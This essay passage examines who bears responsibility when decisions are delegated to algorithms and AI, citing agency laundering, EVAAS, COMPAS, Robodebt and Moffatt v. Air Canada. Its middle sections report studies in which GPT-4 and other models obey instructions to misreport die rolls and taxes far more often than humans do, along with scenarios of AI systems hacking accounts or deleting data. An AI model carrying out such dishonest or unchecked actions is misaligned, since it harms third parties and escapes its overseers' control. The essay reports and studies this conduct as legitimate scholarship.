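Some people hand over a decision to make it hard to trace back to them. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, compares this with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. In the paper's first example, which doesn't involve a computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do it but wants to avoid her colleagues' anger, so she appoints a committee of people she knows agree with her. When others protest, she tells them that the committee decided.

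On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some matter.
2. It makes sure that something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, helps to cause what happens.
3. It presents that other thing as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. It thereby obscures how much it caused itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happened.

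The fifth condition protects honest delegation. Another chair might also expect a committee to abolish the subject, but appoint it because she believes departments should govern themselves. She would owe her colleagues an explanation of why she appointed it, and she could give them a true one.

In one clear public case, the school district in Houston, Texas, set out in 2012 to improve teaching by dismissing its least effective teachers. It relied on EVAAS, a commercial program that estimated each teacher's contribution from pupils' test results, and in the first three years it removed 20% to 25% of the teachers the program rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores because the method was a trade secret. The district also refused to correct mistakes, explaining that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might alter everyone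 else's scores. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court sided with them on their right to due process.

Rubel and colleagues argue that the district met all five conditions. It was responsible for hiring and firing teachers, and it used the program in both. It defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that is different from measuring how much the teacher contributed to it. The American Statistical Association had pointed out that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such scores, and that rankings based on them are unstable. So the district told teachers it was dismissing them for being ineffective when it had poor grounds for thinking they were.

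Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required judges to give other reasons for the sentence. A judge who follows this ruling can't say that the program decided. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might still invent the other reasons after seeing the score, and this would be difficult to detect.

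Rubel and colleagues also warn that talk of a responsibility gap can itself be a way of laundering agency. Suppose the maker of Matthias's robot dog sold it without testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the maker then blames the unpredictability of learning machines, it draws attention away from its decision to sell the toy untested. They leave open whether genuine gaps exist.

### Asking a machine to cheat

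The chair and the school district already knew what they wanted. Experiments led by Nils Köbis and Zoe Rahwan, published in *Nature* in 2025, suggest that being able to delegate to a machine can also make people ask for things they would not do themselves. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the 13 studies, which involved more than 8,000 people. Many used a standard honesty test in which participants see a die roll, report it, and earn more money for reporting a higher number. Some participants reported their own rolls, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

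| Who reports the roll | What the participant does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports the number | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picks training data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
| A machine that pursues a goal | Picks a point on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

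To cheat with rules, a participant has to write down that a two should become a six, whereas with the scale she only has to say that she would like more profit. The only way to earn more than the die allows is to misreport it, so both instructions require false reports, but only the rules state them. Between a third and a half of those who cheated by setting a goal chose the most dishonest option available. Some of them may not have thought about how the machine would raise the profit, in which case the figures overstate how many chose to cheat. That can't explain why about a quarter of participants cheated with rules, since they had to write down each false number.

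In later studies, participants wrote instructions in their own words for a language model and for a human agent. The researchers found only some evidence that people asked the model for more dishonesty. They found a much larger difference in how often human agents and GPT-4 obeyed fully dishonest instructions, such as a request to cheat for the maximum payment. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time.

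| Task | Human agents who obeyed | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Reporting income for tax | 26% | 61% |

About 58% of the human agents did not carry out requests to cheat fully on the die roll, even though they could earn a bonus by complying, compared with about 7% for GPT-4. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 showed the same pattern. All of these models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The most effective safeguard was a line in the user's own prompt that forbade cheating in the task at hand, which offers little protection against a user who wants to cheat.

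A human deputy shares the blame for a wrong, but he may also prevent it, because he would have to live with having done it. A manager who wants to refuse valid claims needs a deputy who will go along with her, whereas with a compliant model she may only need to ask for lower costs. If she knows that wrongful refusals are the only way to lower them, she is as responsible for those refusals as if she had issued each one herself.

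### Whom do observers blame?

Someone who cheats may feel less responsible because a machine did the reporting, and observers may also see her as less responsible. Neither feeling determines how responsible she is, just as a poll can't determine whether a defendant is guilty. But jurors, journalists and voters act on such feelings, so it is useful to know how the feelings affect their decisions.

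Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, studied how people assign responsibility for decisions on whether to release American defendants on bail. They ran two experiments with about 200 people each. In the first, an AI program or a human adviser advised a judge. In the second, the program or a human judge made the decision. Participants read about eight real defendants and rated statements such as "It is the AI program's task to protect the rights of the defendant" from −3 to 3. The statements covered having the task, the authority and the necessary skills, having a duty to oversee the outcome, causing the outcome, justifying the decision, deserving blame or praise, and owing compensation.

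Participants attributed more of the task, authority, skills and oversight to humans than to the program, by at least 0.2 points on each. They gave the program and the humans about the same ratings for blame and for the duty to compensate the people harmed, and these ratings were the lowest of all. They agreed most strongly that the decision-maker, whether a person or a program, should justify the decision. Participants therefore seem to want answers from an AI program without thinking it fully in charge. However, they couldn't assign blame to the court that installed the program, and a program can't pay compensation.

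A more recent study, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), varied how much the user left to the machine. About 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system made money by hacking into bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the user and the AI deserved.

| What the user specified | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
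|---|---|---|
| The goal and the method: make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Only the goal: make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither: the AI decided to seek money and power | 49 | 73 |

A user who never imagined that the system would break the law deserves less blame than one who ordered it to, so the difference between the first two rows may be fair. But a user who leaves out the method because he would rather not mention it would get the same leniency, since both users give the same instruction, "make money." Vague goals also produced the most cheating in the die-roll studies, so people seem most willing to ask for dishonesty in the way observers punish least.

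When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking, participants attributed more of the harm to the person than they had to an AI that did the same hacking. When the story also included the system's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but they did not see the AI as less of a cause.

A court can't order an AI system to pay, so any blame jurors want to give it has to fall on someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested who receives it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, involving a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript or lost business data. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of those who passed the attention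 checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One wrote that an AI that had deleted a company's data deserved most of the blame because it had done so "without checking with anyone first". Blaming the AI was only weakly related to crediting everyday AI systems with planning and self-control, or with feelings (both correlations were about 0.1).

The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again. Three participants had originally given the victim of the leaked manuscript 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The table shows their new answers and how much a victim who lost $100,000 could recover if the user had no money.

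| New division: victim, company, user | If each defendant pays only its own share | If either defendant can be made to pay for both |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first participant moved all the AI's fault to the company, and the second divided it roughly in proportion to the existing shares. The third took fault away from the company and added it to the victim and the user, although the only change was that the AI could no longer bear any. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its fault went to the victim or the user. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed for proportional sharing, this still happened in 26 of the 95 answers for which they could make the calculation.

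The last column illustrates joint and several liability, a rule that lets a victim collect everything she is owed from any defendant at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying it to people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The participants rarely changed their findings after learning what the rule would cost a defendant, even when a calculator on the screen showed them the sums, and those who did gave reasons other than avoiding that cost. This eases the worry that jurors will adjust their findings to spare defendants, but the participants were answering an online survey alone, and real jurors have to argue with one another.

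How much of an AI's share of the fault jurors assign to the company doesn't settle how much the company should bear. An employer normally bears all of an employee's share, and it would be strange if a company could owe less by replacing the employee with software. A user who asks for something illegal may still deserve most of the fault. The third participant's answer is hard to defend on any view, because learning that an AI can't be sued is not evidence that the victim was careless.

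### The nearest person

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can serve a similar purpose. When the system fails, an operator who had little control over it takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's best example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened automatically, as it should have, but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and turned off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish doesn't deny that the operators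 made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

Elish also discusses a crash that is harder to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame, but they also criticized Uber's safety culture. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never requires them to act, and a company that relies on them to do so can foresee that they will sometimes look away.

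An experiment supports Elish's claim about who gets blamed. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Niek Beckers (not the Beckers who defined responsibility for AI systems), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that had been driving itself for a long time and then suddenly signaled its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. He had been reading the news or choosing a podcast in some versions, letting his mind wander in others, and watching the road all along in one.

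Participants recognized that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not hold him less responsible. They held the driver mainly responsible, rating the car and its manufacturer more than 50 points lower on a 100-point scale. Whether he had chosen to read the news or had drifted into a daydream made no significant difference. The idea that a driver is to blame for being unable to react if he lets his attention slip could justify their judgment of the man reading the news. It is a weaker justification for their judgment of the daydreamer, and it does not apply to the driver who was paying full attention.

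The airline could create the same position in its refund office. Suppose it requires an employee to approve every refusal the model proposes and gives her 400 a day. In an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each. Her name is on every letter, and after a scandal the airline can say a human made the final decision. She would have real control only if the airline gave her enough time, the evidence behind each refusal, and the freedom to overrule the model without having to explain each decision to a manager.

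### Is anyone owed a human decision?

An employee with 72 seconds gives the airline someone to blame but does very little for the customer. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that people sometimes deserve a human decision even when a machine would reach the same one. She is writing about judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the person affected. She thinks someone sentenced to life in prison, or denied life-saving treatment by an insurer, is owed a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for a human life. In her view, even an accurate decision made without that appreciation fails to respect them as a person. She adds that people who hand over such decisions stop exercising their own moral judgement, which is a loss to them too.

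This objection is different from the complaint that nobody can be blamed. Even if a hospital accepted full responsibility for its software, compensated every victim and explained every error, Susienka would still object to letting the software decide who gets treatment. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

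Her opponents can also appeal to responsibility. Susienka mentions the view that we may have a duty to hand some decisions to machines because people are so fallible. Suppose that doctors miss 10 out of 100 cancers on a type of scan and a program misses 5. A hospital that insists on human decisions will miss five more cancers in every hundred. It could tell those five patients that a doctor who understood the stakes had looked at their scans, but they would surely rather have had the treatment. Knowingly choosing the less reliable method looks like a failure to take responsibility for them. If the doctors' errors also fall more heavily on some groups of patients, the case against relying on the doctors is stronger.

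A hospital can try to satisfy both sides by letting the program read the scan and having a doctor explain the result and discuss treatment. But if the doctor always defers to the program, she isn't really making the decision, and if she often overrules it, the hospital may lose much of the improvement. The compromise works reasonably well for a scan because the patient either has cancer or doesn't, and he mostly needs a correct diagnosis. Sentencing is different because, although a program may estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, no later event will show how many years he deserved. Susienka's argument is therefore more persuasive about judges than about radiologists. It is weak for a $50 refund, where most customers would probably take the faster and more accurate answer.

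Human decisions can also fail her test. A judge who sentences forty people in a morning without looking up does not bear the weight of any of those decisions. If respect is what matters, a right to a human decision would have to include some of the judge's time and attention, which is expensive to provide.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined most of these failures, using software simple enough for anyone to check by hand. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to reclaim supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The scheme compared the income that recipients had reported each fortnight with the tax office's record of their annual income. If the two didn't match and a recipient couldn't show what they had earned each fortnight, the scheme averaged their annual income across the fortnights and used that average to calculate a debt.

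Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no income. Her average over the year is A$26,000 ÷ 26, or A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and would demand money back. The average is correct, but she didn't earn that amount in any fortnight. It was a reason to ask her employer for the payroll records, but officials treated it as proof of a debt unless she could disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old.

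In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid back a total of about A$751 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not comply with social security law, and that the proposal ministers relied on left this out. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had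 allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. From 2017, members of the welfare appeals tribunal ruled against averaged debts, but the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed the scheme. In 2018 outside lawyers advised the department that averaging was unlawful, and it left their advice as a draft. Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the problem and referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times.

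In the Robodebt scheme, people made the original decision to treat an average as proof. The software applied that rule correctly and, in Alrawashdeh's terms, made only derivative decisions. The people responsible controlled the scheme and many of them had been warned, so they met the usual conditions for blame. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can fairly say that this proves nothing about machines that learn. But even without an unpredictable machine, the officials made it hard for people to find out who had wronged them, through computer-generated letters, long telephone waits, and a rule that made recipients prove their innocence.

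The scheme also fits the definition of agency laundering. The department presented its data-matching as a reliable way to find overpayments, although it had reason to know it wasn't, and people who asked why they owed money received a calculation instead of a legal basis. Many couldn't get a better answer by calling the department, where the staff who took their calls hadn't designed the scheme and couldn't stop it.

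### What courts and legislators have done

The same move failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Besides disowning its chatbot, the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. This kept the chatbot's share of the fault from passing to the customer, to whom some of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment might have assigned it. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

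In October 2026, OpenAI had to account to Australia's parliament for its agent's access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, even though the agent may have taken the steps itself.

California has turned Rivers's reaction into a general rule. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused it autonomously. This removes the simplest way to shift responsibility for a decision to an AI system in court, without requiring a judge to decide whether the system is an agent.

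Under the law, the person suing still has to prove her case, and a defendant may argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. By allowing that last argument, the law leaves open how a developer, a company that deploys the system and a user should divide the damages. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions answers part of this question. Nguyen and colleagues explain that in certain discrimination cases, courts there divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

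If a Californian airline's refund model and a customer's AI agent together cancel another passenger's booking, and that passenger sues, the airline can't defend itself by saying the two systems acted on their own. It can argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the danger, and if the court accepts this, the passenger may lose a negligence claim. The airline could still explain to her what happened, give her a new ticket and test for the problem before the model handles another booking.
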